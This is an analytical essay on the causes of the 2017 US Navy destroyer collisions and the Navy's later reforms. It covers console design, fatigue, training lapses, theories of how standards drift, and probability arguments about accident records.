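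In his January 2018 post, the U.S. Naval Institute blogger objected angrily to the prosecutions. He argued that the two captains were facing courts-martial even though they had not decided to fill vacancies with borrowed sailors or to deploy crews who worked 80 to 100 hours a week. He also criticized a speech that month in which Davidson said sailors had to "be able to handle fatigue" and proposed testing them under more tiring conditions. Davidson had a point, because a crew has to keep working after battle damage, as both crews did after the collisions. The blogger answered that overwork was already testing sailors every day, and that if they did not have enough hours for sleep, work and watches in peacetime, the ships needed more people. His argument fits the Fitzgerald better than Davidson's does, because the ship's watch team was exhausted before any emergency began.

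### A console can work and still be badly designed

Davidson's team found that none of the four accidents had a causal factor linked to the equipment's "material readiness", meaning whether it was in working order. The NTSB agreed about the Fitzgerald. The only fault reported on the ship's bridge or in its Combat Information Center was in a radar display that the crew had shut down, and investigators found that it played no role.

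This finding does not rule out the design of the John S. McCain's steering console as a cause. A console can work as its designers intended and still be badly designed if a tired sailor cannot tell what it is doing. The ship's steering never failed, but two sailors sitting next to each other could not tell which of them had control of it.

The same U.S. Navy reviewers who cleared the equipment's condition were scathing about its design:

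- The controls on the ship-control touch screens were so crowded together that most of the sailors they interviewed used a trackball and buttons instead, and considered the touch-screen throttle unusable.
- Eight of the first 12 ships to receive an earlier version of the system immediately reported losing throttle control from time to time when they changed speed quickly. The consoles handled messages on the network differently, and the Navy took nine months to fix the problem throughout the fleet.
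- The system reported faults so often, and in such densely packed displays, that sailors found the warnings distracting and got used to them.
- The Navy's leading human-factors experts, who study how people use machines, told the reviewers that nobody had brought them in for specific reviews when the Navy modernized its bridges.

The reviewers compared this with Boeing's 777 airliner. When Boeing introduced electronic flight controls, it kept conventional controls in the cockpit and made them feel familiar to pilots. Civilian ships had likewise kept separate physical levers and knobs as their navigation systems became electronic.

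Davidson's team and the NTSB disagreed about how much this had mattered. Davidson's team classed the lack of supporting documentation for the steering system as relevant to the accidents but not a direct contributor. The NTSB found that the poor procedures and the use of backup manual mode both helped cause the collision. Its list of safety issues, reprinted on the U.S. Naval Institute's blog, also included the design of the bridge and navigation system. The NTSB's version is more convincing because the crew lost control of the ship during a transfer for which they had no posted procedure.

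The design made the mistake easy but not inevitable. Crews on other ships with integrated bridge systems had avoided such a collision, and the captain could have chosen the computer-assisted mode or left the controls as they were until the more experienced team arrived. The design also explains little about the Fitzgerald's collision. The ship's bridge radar could not display merchant ships' identification signals, but other screens could, and the officer of the deck had seen the ACX Crystal's lights.

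These consoles resulted from the Navy's effort to save money by running ships with fewer people, not from operating tempo. Between 2003 and 2005, the Navy sought approval to develop a bridge for a team of three, with more automation and less help from the Combat Information Center. It went back to larger crews in 2013, but the documents delivered with the John S. McCain's new system were still based on the smaller team.

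The ship received its final guidance on crew and training only three months before installation began, and it left out the training needed by the enlisted sailors who would steer. The Navy already knew how to handle the change properly. Its guidance for a submarine about to go through a similar upgrade was much blunter, listing the watch qualifications that the new equipment would cancel and setting out a plan for earning them again.

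### Was it a shortage of money?

Davidson's team ruled out funding problems for the Japan-based ships only in direct readiness, which covers crewing, training, equipping and sustaining existing ships, and even there it made an exception for crewing. It found that a lack of money had slowed the replacement of old bridge systems and delayed a new navigation radar. Both existing types of navigation radar on cruisers and destroyers stationed overseas had consistently missed the Navy's availability targets over the previous two years.

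After a task force reported in 2012, the Navy budgeted about $458 million over five years to modernize some bridge systems. Several offices bought equipment separately, and some crews installed their own commercial radars, which occasionally interfered with other sensors. The John S. McCain's console was a recent purchase, and her sailors understood it less well than the one it replaced. Bayer and Roughead argued that more money would help with maintenance and the number of ships but would not fix the Navy's structure, training or culture, and the history of the bridge systems supports their argument.

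Tight budgets help explain why there were too few ready ships for the missions, but not why commanders kept accepting the missions. Even with a fixed number of ships, someone could have turned down an exercise or a port visit.

### Could four accidents in one year have been bad luck?

Davidson's team listed eight major collisions and groundings of Navy ships in the ten years from 2007 to 2016, an average of 0.8 a year. In 2017 there were four. A standard way to judge such a jump is the Poisson distribution, which gives the chance of seeing a certain number of rare events when they happen independently and at a steady average rate. If the average is *m*, the chance of exactly *k* accidents in a year is

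P(k) = e^(−m) × m^k / k!

With *m* = 0.8, the chances of zero, one, two and three accidents are about 44.9, 35.9, 14.4 and 3.8 percent. They total 99.1 percent, leaving about 0.9 percent for four or more. At that rate, the Navy would expect a year with at least four accidents roughly once a century.

This sounds decisive, but it is sensitive to choices that someone could reasonably make differently.

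| Question | Chance |
| --- | --- |
| Four or more accidents in 2017, at 0.8 a year | 0.9% |
| The same, with the average raised by 40% for extra time at sea | 2.7% |
| Three or more, leaving out the Lake Champlain | 4.7% |
| Four or more in at least one of the 11 years from 2007 to 2017, at 0.8 a year | 9.5% |

The second row accounts for ships having more accidents when they spend more time at sea, even if their crews are as good as ever. This adjustment is generous because it applies the increase among the Japan-based cruisers and destroyers to the whole Navy. The third row matters because the Lake Champlain's collision did relatively minor damage and might not count as a major accident under a stricter definition. But that definition might also exclude some of the earlier eight accidents, which would lower the average and make 2017 look unusual again.

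The last row deals with a more serious problem. People singled out 2017 because accidents had already happened that year, and the more years one looks through, the more likely it is that one of them will be bad by chance alone. If all 12 accidents were scattered at random over the 11 years, at least four would land in the same year about one time in five.

The average is also uncertain because it rests on only eight events. The model assumes that the risk stayed constant over a decade in which the Navy changed its crews, training and schedules.

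Geography is a better reason to doubt that 2017 was just bad luck. All four of that year's accidents happened in the Western Pacific. Only one of the eight earlier accidents is listed as happening there, the minesweeper Guardian's grounding on a Philippine reef in 2013. The others whose locations are given include a collision near the Strait of Hormuz and groundings in Turkey and off Hawaii. This comparison was also made after the fact, but accidents in a purely random bad year would probably have been more spread out.

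The number of deaths is weak evidence about what caused the collisions, because where a ship is struck can decide whether anyone dies and has little to do with how well her crew had trained. Both destroyers were hit beside compartments full of sleeping sailors. When the destroyer Porter collided with a tanker in 2012, the major damage to her hull was above the waterline.

### What operating tempo can explain

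The accident record suggests that a busy schedule alone was not enough to cause a collision, but it doesn't rule tempo out as a cause. Of the 11 cruisers and destroyers based at Yokosuka in mid-2017, eight had no major accident in the first eight months of that year. The Navy as a whole had none in 2015 or 2016, while the Japan-based ships' time at sea was rising steeply. But serious collisions are rare even for badly prepared ships, and at the old average rate the Navy would go two years in a row without a major accident about one time in five. Skills may also take a year or two to fade as experienced people leave.

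The Fitzgerald had recently come out of a long stay in the yard, and in June 2017 her crew was under pressure to finish her certifications and return to her missions. A count of her days at sea does not measure that pressure. The NTSB concluded that several of her watchstanders were probably acutely fatigued because of the schedule on the day leading up to the collision. The collision also happened half an hour before the period from about 0200 to 0600 when people are normally least alert.

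Fatigue is the most direct link between tempo and either accident, but no one can show that the officer of the deck would have called the captain if she had slept more. She did call him about traffic at 0033, when she was about as tired as she would be an hour later, and she chose not to call at other times that night. More sleep might still have improved her judgment.

The link to operating tempo is weaker for the John S. McCain, even though that is the collision for which the NTSB listed the Navy's oversight first among the causes. More weeks in port would not have taught her helmsmen to transfer the steering if their trainers did not know how and the qualification did not require it. Tempo may have affected the captain's decision to let his crew sleep until 0600. McGrath noted that press stories about exhaustion on the Fitzgerald had appeared by then. But the captain also wanted to keep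 sailors off the deck in the dark, and a captain with a well-rested crew might have made the same choice.

A proper test of operating tempo's role would compare many ships' workload, sleep and missed training with how often each ship came too close to another vessel. The Navy could not do this in 2017 because it had no system for sharing near-miss reports across the surface force, and Davidson's team recommended creating one. Without those records, the evidence supports only the conclusion that the pace of operations reduced the Japan-based crews' training time and rest, and made their mistakes more likely and harder to catch. Nobody has shown that a slower schedule alone would have prevented either collision.

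## How does pressure lower standards without anyone deciding to lower them?

However busy her schedule, a destroyer in Japan still needed current certifications in 2017, and her captain had to explain in writing any that had lapsed. But Spencer (2018), in *Statement of Secretary Richard V Spencer*, told two House subcommittees that Navy leaders had gradually accepted more risk to carry out their missions, and that standards "were relaxed to meet operational and fiscal demands." He did not say who had relaxed them. People at several headquarters made small decisions, such as moving an exercise or accepting a form, and the standard that crews met in practice fell, mostly without anyone deciding that a crew in Japan could manage with less training.

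The Navy did lower some standards deliberately. It closed its course for new surface officers in 2003 and later lowered the target for experienced sailors on the Japan-based ships. Someone signed those decisions, so a later leader could find and reverse them, as happened with the course. The lapse in certifications was harder to reverse because no single decision had caused it.

### How the exception became normal

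The findings of the U.S. Navy's reviewers under Admiral Davidson fit together as a sequence:

1. Commanders ask for more than the ships can do. Headquarters had no effective way to work out how many ready ships they had, so they took risks to meet requests at short notice.
2. Training gives way first, because the loss does not show at once. A crew that misses an exercise can still get under way the next morning. Davidson's team found that the bridge crews in the four accidents had not rehearsed emergencies, which is when the missing practice matters most.
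3. A commander grants an exception. The captain submits a plan for the lapsed certification and headquarters accepts it. The reviewers thought these plans made ships look "persistently available even without full certification."
4. Nothing happens. The ship completes her mission, and the people who sent her take the good outcome as evidence that they judged the risk correctly.
5. The exception becomes the baseline. By routinely using ships that fell short, the reviewers wrote, leaders "marginalized the standard." A full set of certifications was no longer a condition for sailing and became something to catch up on when there was time.
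6. Reports upward describe a plan instead of a risk. The reviewers found that the surface force had learned to respond to a shortfall by delaying some training and then carrying on "without real risk mitigation." An admiral could read when a crew hoped to train but learn little about what it could not do until then.
7. Refusing a mission comes to look like failure. When nearly every ship sails with something lapsed, a captain who gives a lapse as his reason for staying in port seems to be admitting that he can't do what other captains do. Crews in Japan told the reviewers that their captain could not say no.

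The sequence also repeats itself. If no captain refuses a mission, headquarters get no sign that they are asking for too much, so they ask again.

Davidson's team documented these steps across the fleet but did not follow any one ship through all seven, so the evidence for their order is weaker than the evidence for each step. Several steps probably happened at the same time, since most of the decline in certifications took place within two years.

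The reviewers considered the Japan-based ships "fragile relative to other fleets." Elsewhere, one command prepared ships and another used them, so an officer who wanted to send an unready ship had to deal with someone whose job was to get it ready. This separation should interrupt the sequence at the third step, but it did not always do so. The Lake Champlain, based in San Diego, also had a lapsed surface warfare certification when it collided.

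### When "can-do" becomes "must-do"

The Navy has good reason to want captains who try to complete a mission with whatever they have, because a warship may have to fight with damaged equipment and missing people. Davidson's team warned against changing this "can-do" culture carelessly. They thought it became harmful when headquarters demanded a hard task instead of the crew choosing it, or when objections from below did not get through.

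Some captains made their sailors less likely to object. The U.S. Navy's reviewers wrote that leaders who feel pressed to perform and badly equipped to succeed can stop listening to anyone whose advice seems to get in the way. Their sailors then learn to keep doubts to themselves. Sailors who believe, even wrongly, that their captain cannot refuse an assignment also have little reason to tell him that the ship is not ready.

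The evidence here is weaker than for the certifications. It comes from interviews about what crews believed, and the reviewers did not report how many missions captains had tried to refuse or what happened to the captains who tried. The interviews therefore don't show whether a refusal would have ended a career. But when a mission was so poorly justified that a captain should have refused it, his crew's assumption that he wouldn't was itself a problem.

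Sailors also took a "can-do" attitude toward fatigue. Davidson's team described crews as conscious of safety in general but complacent about fatigue, with an "unsubstantiated optimism" that motivation and caffeine could make up for lost sleep. The reviewers cited findings that performance can fall by as much as 30 percent after one night without sleep, and by up to 60 percent during a second night of continuous mental work. These figures describe total sleep loss, so they overstate the effect of a short night's sleep, but they show why a determined crew is a poor judge of whether it is fit to continue.

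The must-do attitude explains the schedule better than it explains the decisions on the two bridges. Three of the four ships were on routine business when they had their accidents. The John S. McCain's captain did consider fatigue, and he delayed calling his most skilled people so that the crew could rest. But because of the pressure, he was already choosing between rest and skilled people at the controls when he should have had both.

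### Theories of how standards drift

The sociologist Diane Vaughan had described part of this sequence at NASA. She studied the 1986 loss of the space shuttle Challenger and later worked for the board that investigated the 2003 loss of Columbia. Her 1996 book on Challenger popularized the term "normalization of deviance," according to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*.

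The Challenger accident began with the O-rings, the seals in the joints of the shuttle's booster rockets. The design did not allow for any erosion of the seals, but engineers found some after the second shuttle flight. According to *NASA Cultures* (Vaughan, 2006), they examined the damage, calculated that the seal could have survived more, and concluded that the erosion was within a safety margin. This gave them a precedent for accepting erosion again.

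Vaughan explains why more damage did not alarm the engineers. Sometimes the flight after one with erosion had little or none, so they thought they had solved the problem. Sometimes the conditions seemed too unusual to recur. And when damage appeared often enough, they took it to mean that the shuttle was behaving as predicted. NASA would stop flights to repair a clear threat, such as a cracked fuel duct, but its schedule and budget did not allow it to thoroughly study an ambiguous problem that the shuttle seemed to tolerate.

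The Navy treated its ships in much the same way. It would keep a destroyer in port if the ship could not steer, but probably not if the crew was out of practice. Vaughan's account also shows that this can happen without anyone being lazy or dishonest. NASA's engineers and managers believed they had done everything possible for safety because they had followed all the rules. A staff officer in Japan who had a completed plan on file for every lapsed certification could have believed the same.

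Columbia is in some ways the closer parallel. A piece of insulating foam broke off the shuttle's fuel tank during launch and damaged the wing. NASA had expected some damage to the shuttle's heat-shielding tiles from the start and had budgeted for replacing them, so after the first flight in 1981 staff classed foam strikes as a maintenance problem. Before Challenger, engineers had written worried memos about the O-rings, but Vaughan found no such record for the foam. The readiness cycle in Japan had a similar flaw. It reserved no time for training, so when crews trained between missions, planners had no reason to see that as a departure from the plan.

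The theory fits the Navy less well because a missed exercise leaves nothing like the burned seal that NASA's engineers could measure after each flight. The engineers misjudged what that evidence meant. Headquarters in Japan accepted a new training date without examining what skills the crew had lost, so better judgment alone would not have helped much. The engineers Vaughan studied also followed the rules as they understood them, whereas the Fitzgerald's officer of the deck broke an order that her captain had left in force.

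Vaughan mentions money and deadlines, but Jens Rasmussen, a Danish engineer who had spent decades studying industrial hazards, made pressure the center of his theory. In *Risk management in a dynamic society*, Rasmussen (1997) asked why work tends to move toward danger. He pictured an organization's work as moving about in a space with three boundaries, beyond which the organization fails economically, the workload becomes unacceptable, or the work is no longer safe.

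Managers push for efficiency to avoid economic failure, and workers look for ways to save effort to avoid overload. Both pressures move the work toward the boundary of safe operation. People keep trying small changes to improve how they work, which Rasmussen compared to Brownian movement, the random jostling of tiny particles in a fluid. Without pressure, these changes would go in every direction, but steady pressure turns them into a drift toward the boundary. Safety campaigns push the other way. People can cross the boundary without knowing it because they judge safety by where they think it is.

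Rasmussen did not think that better obedience would solve this. He wrote that workers practically never follow rules to the letter, because a rule usually covers one task and they are doing several at once. This is why civil servants can disrupt an office by working strictly according to the rules. It is also why investigators can easily find somebody after an accident who broke a rule by following normal practice, and that person is likely to be punished.

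His example from the sea was the ferry Herald of Free Enterprise, which capsized off the Belgian port of Zeebrugge in 1987. He traced the accident to decisions about the ship's design, the harbor berths, the cargo, the number of passengers, the timetable and the crew's working patterns. Different people made these decisions at different times, each trying to save money or effort, and none of them could see how the choices combined. Once the choices had combined, a single act could set off the accident.

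The John S. McCain's collision looks similar. Different people had bought her console, lent her sailors from another ship and ordered the crew to split the controls in a busy strait. Each decision had a reason, but together they left an inexperienced crew one mistake away from losing control of the ship.

Other parts of the model fit the Navy badly. A company that refuses too much work may go bankrupt, but the Seventh Fleet could not. Its commanders instead faced an unfilled mission, and the headquarters that asked for it bore little of the lost training and sleep. Rasmussen's workers also drift toward an easier day, while the crews in Japan were working longer hours than the Navy's own standard allowed. Small shortcuts, such as leaving a watch early for a meal, may have been a way to save effort, but the overall pressure had already pushed these crews past a reasonable workload. On the McCain,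 the safety boundary also moved when the shipyard installed the new console in 2016, which left sailors closer to it even if they kept working exactly as before.

*Modeling Rasmussen’s Dynamic Modeling Problem* describes a computer simulation of Rasmussen's theory that reproduced the drift in several scenarios. This suggests that the theory is consistent, but it is weak evidence that real organizations behave this way, because the modelers built his assumptions into the simulation.

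In *Friendly Fire* (2000), Scott Snook, an Army officer who taught at West Point, examined how American fighter pilots shot down two US Army helicopters over northern Iraq in 1994, killing 26 people. He called the underlying process practical drift, "the slow steady uncoupling of practice from written procedure." Each group separately adapts the rules to suit its own work, and repetition without trouble makes the new habit seem legitimate. This becomes dangerous when the groups have to rely on one another, because each expects the others to be following the written rules.

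People on both ships relied on support they were not getting. The Fitzgerald's executive officer relied on a surface warfare coordinator who was doing little for the bridge. Some of the Lake Champlain's sailors relied on their team's log of nearby ships, which the team had neglected. The U.S. Navy's reviewers found that the team was also not using its electronic plot for tracking ships at the time of the collision.

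But Snook's groups could drift apart because they rarely depended on each other. A ship's bridge and Combat Information Center are supposed to work together on every watch, so their crews had many chances to notice the drift. Snook's theory also concerns people adapting rules where the work is done, while in Japan much of the change came from headquarters that took away training time. The McCain's helmsmen could hardly have drifted from a written procedure for transferring the controls, because nobody had posted one.

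### Why a clean record is weak evidence

All of these accounts depend on people being reassured by success. A simple calculation shows how little reassurance the record could offer. Suppose a fleet has 11 ships and goes two years without a serious accident, which gives it 22 ship-years of experience. This is close to the situation of the cruisers and destroyers in Japan in 2015 and 2016. If each ship has the same chance *p* of an accident every year, and one ship's luck does not affect another's, the chance of a clean record is

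(1 − p)^22

| Yearly risk per ship | Chance of no accident in 22 ship-years | Average time between accidents in a fleet of 11 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 80% | 9 years |
| 2% | 64% | 4½ years |
| 5% | 32% | Under 2 years |
| 13% | 5% | 8 months |

A fleet with a 5 percent risk would have an accident about every two years, which no navy would accept. Yet it would have roughly a one-in-three chance of getting through two years without one. At the usual 95 percent confidence level, a clean record of this length rules out only risks above roughly 13 percent.

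The Navy had eight major accidents in ten years among roughly 280 ships, or about 0.3 percent per ship each year. Each ship in Japan could have been 17 times as likely as that average to have one, and the group would still have had a fair chance of going two years without a major accident.

Two years without an accident should make a commander slightly more confident that the risk is low, but they are a poor reason to cancel training. Suppose he begins by thinking that the annual risk of an accident for each ship is equally likely to be 1 percent or 5 percent. After 11 ships go two years without an accident, he should put the odds at about 71 to 29 in favor of the lower risk. To show with 95 percent confidence that the risk was below 1 percent, the same ships would need about 27 years without an accident, and by then the Navy would have replaced all the crews and many of the ships.

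Counting close calls would reveal a change in risk much sooner. If ships had ten close calls for every accident, 22 ship-years would produce an average of about two close calls at an annual accident risk of 1 percent, and 11 at a risk of 5 percent. A commander could see that difference if crews reported honestly. The ten-to-one ratio is only an illustration, because the surface force had no shared system for reporting close calls, so the real ratio can't be calculated.

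Leaders mostly had accident counts to judge safety by, and the U.S. Navy's reviewers thought the falling total before 2017 had helped create a "false sense of safety and security." That total must have included many lesser accidents. The most serious ones, eight collisions and groundings on the reviewers' list, were too few to show a trend in either direction. Three happened between 2007 and 2011 and five between 2012 and 2016, with none in 2015 or 2016.

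The Naval Safety Center, which analyzes the Navy's accidents, was also better at measuring workplace injuries than the risks of operating ships. Regulations required it to track injuries, which are fairly easy to count, but for operating risks it relied on whatever accident and hazard reports others sent in. Davidson's team compared this with conditions at BP and its government regulators before the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig exploded in 2010. Injury figures improve when a sailor wears a safety harness and avoids a fall, but they don't measure whether the bridge team can track six ships at night.

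Davidson's team thought that ships just out of long repairs, including three of the four in the 2017 accidents, were more vulnerable because their crews had lost practice. Past accident records did not show this pattern. The team answered that earlier crews might have avoided accidents for other reasons. They were right that a lack of accidents does not prove a practice is safe, but four ships are too few to prove that long repairs put crews at greater risk.

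### Is drift visible only in hindsight?

Anyone who knows that a ship collided can look back through her records and find departures from the rules, but they might find just as many aboard a ship that arrived safely. Davidson's team saw the small lapses aboard the four ships as evidence of long-standing "organizational drift", though it already knew the outcomes when it looked for them. Vaughan warned against such "luxuries of retrospection" and insisted on judging each decision by what people knew when they made it.

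This is a strong objection to some of the evidence. Investigators learned about the Lake Champlain's missing log because she had hit a fishing vessel, and they had no comparable examination of every cruiser that hadn't. Even a measure that worsened before the accidents might have been a false alarm. For example, reports of broken equipment on ships based overseas roughly doubled between 2009 and 2014, but there were no major accidents in the next two years. A commander who stopped operations over every bad figure would have stopped them many times.

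The hindsight objection is much weaker against the certification figures, because auditors and Navy staff had recorded the lapses and the cancelled repair periods before the fatal collisions. They could already see that more and more crews were missing the checks meant to show they were ready.

Davidson's team wrote that the surface force lacked robust ways to measure leading indicators, the signs that conditions are getting worse before an accident. Spencer likewise called for much wider use of them. Some of the figures already existed, but headquarters treated them mainly as a scheduling problem. A commander could not have used them to predict which ship would collide or when, but he could have seen from them that he no longer knew how safe his ships were. That was reason enough to hold some back and test their crews. The rules did not require him to do this, because they called for only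 another plan after each new lapse.

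## Did the Navy's reforms last?

In October 2017 the Navy cancelled every mitigation plan that allowed a ship to sail with a lapsed certification, as Admiral Davidson's team had recommended. Fleet commanders also checked whether each operational ship had the crew, training and equipment to go to sea. According to the U.S. Navy's *Readiness Reform Oversight Committee* (2019), a progress report from the senior leaders who ran the reforms, 15 of the 18 ships based in Japan passed. The other three stayed in port for more training and repairs.

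It is surprising that as many as fifteen ships passed, because nearly every ship in Japan had had at least one lapsed certification. Some crews may have caught up within weeks. But the Navy described the checks as part of an effort to enforce "minimum safety standards," so they probably required less than a full set of certifications. Even so, the three ships that failed could have sailed under the old system if they had a plan on file.

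The Navy then permanently required the check before a ship first got under way after maintenance, when its crew was likely to be most out of practice.

### New rules for sending out a ship

Davidson's team had asked for "firebreaks," barriers to stop standards from sliding again. The U.S. Pacific Fleet's *Surface Force commander directing the future of the Surface Fleet* (2018) described the first steps. Among other things, the surface force commander told crews to broadcast their identification signals in heavy traffic, which the Fitzgerald had not done, and to keep watch schedules that let people sleep at the same time each day.

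Anyone who operated a ship outside the surface force commander's guidance now had to notify a four-star fleet commander. This made it harder for a staff officer to approve a lapse quietly, but the rule was weaker than one requiring the admiral's consent. In the Pacific, that admiral was the commander of the Pacific Fleet, who also had to find ships for missions.

The Navy also set up Naval Surface Group Western Pacific, a separate headquarters. Davidson's team had wanted it, but Bayer and Roughead had opposed it as another layer of staff. It supervised repairs for the ships in Japan and took over their basic certification. By February 2019 it had managed 18 repair periods. Captains now had a headquarters nearby whose main job was to get their ships ready, and which was not responsible for the Seventh Fleet's missions.

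The most direct repair was to the schedule in Japan, which had reserved no time for training. The Navy added a training period after every maintenance period and increased dedicated maintenance time by 30 percent. If the cycle remained 24 months long, the increase would have raised maintenance from about eight months to a little over ten, with the extra time coming out of missions. But training periods help only if the Navy doesn't cancel them for missions, and the progress report didn't give the number that had gone ahead.

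### What the oversight committee counted

The Readiness Reform Oversight Committee began with 117 recommendations from the two 2017 reviews and several other reports. It removed six that duplicated other work and rejected eight, leaving 103. The Navy had carried out 11 of the Davidson team's recommendations by early January 2018, and by February 2019 it had carried out 91 of the 103 on the committee's list.

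The committee promised to "focus on outcomes, not inputs," but most of its figures measured inputs, such as courses planned, radars ordered and workshops held. This was reasonable after only a year, when few outcomes could have been visible. But it means the 91 completed recommendations, though a measure of how much the Navy did, are very little evidence of whether its crews had become safer.

The Navy removed five officers from the path to command after the first 103 rounds of a new pass-or-fail assessment for officers about to take command of a ship. This is one of the more convincing figures because some experienced officers failed, which is better evidence of a working standard than if everyone had passed.

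The Navy cut 63 inspection and assistance visits, about a quarter of the total if it was counting from the 238 that a ship could receive in a cycle. The cut gave captains more time for training and repairs, but it could have made ships less safe if it removed the wrong visits.

### The 2018 test of officers of the deck

The committee's report describes a surprise check of 164 qualified officers of the deck from ships across the fleet. Instructors from the Surface Warfare Officers School gave each officer a written test and assessed how well they applied the collision rules in practice. Without notice, captains could not coach their officers or put forward only the best.

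About 91 percent of the officers, or roughly 149, passed the written test, but the assessors found deficiencies in how officers applied the rules. The committee published no score for applying the rules, which is closer than the written test to what happens on a bridge at night. The results suggest that officers could learn the rules well enough to pass an exam and still be unable to act on them when several ships were approaching.

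The Navy used the findings to design harder simulator exercises and two new courses for junior officers of the deck. It planned to start the training by June 2019 and to add another course for officers of the deck in 2021. It also changed the career path to give new officers 48 months at sea in total, and introduced a logbook to record their experience there. Simulator upgrades would let the bridge and Combat Information Center teams train together, which the old simulators did not allow. The school's trainers regained Coast Guard certification in July 2018.

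These changes addressed many of the weaknesses that Davidson's team had found, but the Navy still needed to find out whether they worked. In a later report on officer training, GAO asked the Navy to assess ship-driving skills routinely, set standard criteria for qualifying ship drivers, and plan how it would analyze the logbooks. The Navy agreed. A single surprise check gives a baseline, but the Navy would need to repeat the same kind of check to see whether officers were improving.

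### Better watch schedules, but little more sleep

In November 2017 the surface force issued a fatigue policy that called for fixed watch hours, at least seven hours of sleep, workdays of no more than 12 hours and no more than eight hours of continuous work. By early 2019 every ship had reported complying, though the oversight committee had heard that compliance was uneven during busy operations.

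The GAO checked by asking the officers. For its 2021 report on fatigue and crewing, it surveyed a random sample of surface warfare officers in 2020. Of the 351 who gave usable answers, 143 had been at sea in the previous year and had stood watch in charge of the bridge, the Combat Information Center or the engines. The auditors based their estimates on those 143:

| What officers reported about their latest deployment | Share |
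| --- | --- |
| The ship assigned a watch schedule designed around regular sleep | Nearly 90% |
| They slept at least seven hours a day | 14% |
| They slept five hours or less | 67% |
| The ship did not hold their workdays to 12 hours | 88% |
| The ship did not hold their shifts to eight hours | 82% |
| Leaders did not consider individual fatigue in routine operations | 38% |

The survey's margin of error was as much as ten percentage points, and only 41 percent of those asked responded, so the most tired officers may have been more likely to respond. But a separate Navy survey that year drew more than 10,000 responses and found that sailors slept an average of 5.4 hours. The figures from Davidson's team implied an average of about 5.75 hours before the reforms. The two averages may not be strictly comparable, but they provide no evidence that sailors were sleeping longer.

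The new watch schedules were a real change, but people who came off watch still had repairs, meetings and drills to get through. Davidson's team had warned in 2017 that a better watch schedule would not be enough unless ships also reduced the workload. The Navy's survey later found that sailors spent 69 percent of their waking time on work.

The Navy's checks would have missed much of this. From early 2020, trainers used a checklist that included questions about watch rotations, but they visited each ship only about once every three years. They could see whether a ship had the right practices in place but not whether its crew was rested. In December 2020 the Navy revised the policy, raised the minimum sleep to seven and a half hours and directed captains to follow the guidelines. It also dropped the eight-hour limit on continuous work, which most ships had not been following.

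### Why the crew shortage seemed to grow

The GAO found that the average shortfall in ships' enlisted crews almost doubled, from 8 percent of required positions in October 2016 to 15 percent in September 2020.

The shortfall grew partly because the Navy raised its estimate of how many sailors its ships needed. After recalculating the workload, it increased the required crews of several types of ship, including cruisers and destroyers, by 6 to 10 percent. For example, a ship that needed 300 sailors and was 8 percent short would have 276 aboard. If the Navy then raised the requirement to 324 and the ship was 15 percent short, it would have 275. The crew would be almost the same size, and the wider gap would mostly reflect a more realistic count of the work.

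Until February 2021, the Navy internally measured crewing against funded positions, which made ships look better staffed than they were. The oversight committee reported in 2019 that Japan-based ships, taken together, had filled all their positions at sea, compared with a Navy average of 95 percent. If the committee used the same measure, the ships could still have lacked some of the sailors their workload required.

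Crews later grew, and by October 2023 ships had on average 14 more sailors than in the summer of 2017, according to the surface force (Military Times, 2023). The Navy was also developing a 15-year plan to crew the fleet fully. Fourteen more sailors help substantially on a destroyer with about 300 people aboard, but the plan's length suggests the Navy was still far from having the crews it said it needed.

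### When a recommendation is closed

The GAO made eight recommendations on fatigue, crewing and training, and the Navy accepted all of them. A GAO follow-up that Military Times covered in October 2023 counted four as complete. In January 2026 the number was still four, according to the auditors' running record of the recommendations. Even the completed ones often concerned what the Navy measured or wrote down:

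| What the GAO asked for | Status | What had changed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Require ships to collect good fatigue data | Closed | A rule of September 2022 requires it, but two trials of sleep monitoring lacked money to expand |
| Report crews against the positions ships need | Closed | Leaders can see the real shortage, though this does not fill a position |
| Use required crews to project future needs | Closed | The Navy calculated that it would need 3,000 to 10,000 more people over 30 years than its usual method showed |
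| Act on the causes of fatigue | Open | The Navy is working on paperwork and mattresses, but shortages remain |
| Find and help ships that do not follow the fatigue policy | Partly addressed | Surveys and assessments have begun |

The auditors were right to close these recommendations, because the Navy had carried them out. Commanders need better information before they can fix a shortage. But closing a recommendation does not prove that crews were better rested.

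In a 2022 Navy survey, mattresses ranked second only to workload as a cause of poor sleep, and the Navy expects to finish developing new ones by September 2028. It expects to know by September 2027 how it will pay for and introduce a fatigue management system. The GAO, quoted by HSToday, credited the Navy with "significant actions" on fatigue, but it expected the underlying problem to persist until ships had enough qualified sailors.

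### Keeping the officers it trained

The fleet benefits less from longer training if officers leave soon afterward. In June 2021 the GAO reported that surface warfare officers were leaving their field earlier and at higher rates than officers in similar Navy communities, such as aviation and submarines. According to FEDweek's account of the report, 33 percent of surface warfare officers remained after ten years, compared with 45 percent of officers in those similar communities. Only 12 percent of women in the surface force remained, compared with 39 percent of men.

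GAO auditors called the changes to officers' careers since the collisions "minor." The Navy still expected officers to be generalists who moved between departments and types of ship. In the GAO's survey, described by The Maritime Executive, an estimated 65 percent of surface officers thought specialized careers would prepare them best, while 16 percent preferred the existing path. About half did not want to command a ship. A Navy survey reported by MOAA, an association of military officers, found that 44 percent of junior officers wanted to command a ship, and that stress, administrative work and a "toxic culture" were among the reasons others did not.

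These surveys don't show that specialists would avoid more collisions. Submarines, where the same technicians operated and repaired the navigation equipment, offer some support for specializing. But a captain has to understand the whole ship, and an officer who has worked only in engineering may be poorly prepared to supervise a bridge.

### The Harry S. Truman's collision

The accident most like the Fitzgerald's came on 12 February 2025, when the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman collided with the merchant ship Besiktas-M near Port Said, Egypt. Task & Purpose's *USS Harry S Truman collision was nearly ‘catastrophic,’ investigation finds* reports that the captain left the bridge at 10:55 p.m., planning to sleep until 3 a.m. The carrier was soon moving at 19 knots in traffic, although its plan called for 10 knots and then 5.

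The captain had told the officer of the deck to notify him if another vessel came within 1,000 yards. As the carrier passed other ships, the officer consulted neither him nor the Combat Information Center. The bridge team then misjudged which way the Besiktas-M was turning. When the captain got back to the bridge, the Besiktas-M was 500 yards away. The officer ordered hard left rudder, the captain ordered hard right 15 seconds later, and the ships collided at 11:45.

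Nobody was hurt, but an admiral who reviewed the investigation thought an impact 100 feet farther forward would probably have broken into a compartment where 120 sailors were asleep. Investigators compared the collision with the Fitzgerald's because both bridge teams made poor decisions and failed to work properly with the people supporting them.

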